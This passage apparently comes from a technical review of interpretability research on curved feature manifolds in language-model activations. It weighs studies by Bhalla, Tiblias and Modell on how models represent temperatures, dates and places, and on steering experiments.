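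Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains many of the disappointing results from steering with single elements. It may explain some of them, but steering also fails when the model does not encode the concept at all for a given prompt.

### Prompts that vary one concept

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, whereas Michaud saw only two clear shapes among roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral. Michaud's search measured how often a cluster of dictionary elements forms a striking shape, though dilution and cosine clustering could have hidden some curves. Bhalla and colleagues instead picked nine concepts, nearly all with ordered values, and looked at the activations for each. Many features of text, such as the name of a person or a programming language, have no obvious order, and the results for these nine concepts are little evidence about such features.

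The prompts also make curves easier to find. In "Today it's 71 degrees Fahrenheit outside", only the number changes between prompts, so the leading principal components capture little besides temperature. According to Karkada and colleagues, the leading components follow slow variation along a continuum, so a smooth curve should appear whenever nearby values have more similar activations than distant ones. The plot can look just as clear when that similarity is weak. In ordinary text, temperature would account for a tiny share of the variation.

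Three of the nine prompt sets insert a number (a temperature, an age or a year), so their curves may partly reflect how the model represents numbers in general. Bhalla and colleagues also classify temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, which are weaker evidence against one-dimensional features than a ring or a bowl.

In the night-sky study, how clearly the sphere appeared depended on the wording of the prompts. It appeared in the top eight principal components when the prompts were about what lies near an object. With general prompts such as "X was named after", it was almost absent from the top eight and only faintly present in the top 32.

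The best-fitting shape can also change with the question a model is asked. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared seven candidate shapes, including a circle, a line and separate clusters. For each shape, they looked for a linear projection in which the distances between activations matched it, then tested the projection on examples left out of the fit. They gave three small models people's birthdays and asked questions about them. A circle fitted the dates best when the question was who was the oldest or first, and clusters fitted best when it was who was born in a particular season. Adding noise to the dimensions that held the fitted shape made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random dimensions had almost no effect, so the models use these dimensions to answer.

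### Finding a curve among other information

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) avoids the problem of prompts that differ in only one respect. It uses Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. These titles and places come from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and differ in many ways besides date and location.

Unlike an ordinary probe for the year, Modell's "Manifold Probe" also learns what to predict. It first finds the function of the year that a linear probe can predict best, then the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each function f₁, f₂, … it estimates the direction u₁, u₂, … along which the model writes it. The curve is then

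φ(year) = f₁(year)u₁ + f₂(year)u₂ + …

On a flat ring of months, a linear probe could read only the first two functions, a cosine and a sine. Modell argues that such curves are compatible with both the linear hypothesis and superposition, since the shape of the curve determines which functions a linear probe can read.

For release dates, the first function was almost exactly the year, which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's result, but linear probes could also read several other functions. Combinations of the functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For places, linear probes could read the best function more easily than latitude or longitude, and many combinations identified single states.

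Separate directions for states would also produce that last result. Gurnee and Tegmark had worried that directions for individual countries could produce their world map, and the new probe does not rule this out. The probe also assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about it. That is not true of music, for example, where a direction for disco would help identify the 1970s.

Modell then steered the model by adding a large multiple of φ for a target year at the last token of a title. This made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, and there was none from about layer 20 onward. The experiment shows that the model uses this part of the activation, but not that the bends matter, because Modell did not also try steering along a single direction for the year.

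Modell tested only dates and places, but the same probe could help show how a model represents weekdays. At most six non-constant functions of the seven days can be uncorrelated with one another. If each day had its own equally strong direction, all six would be about equally easy to read. If the days lay on a nearly flat ring, two would be much easier to read than the other four.
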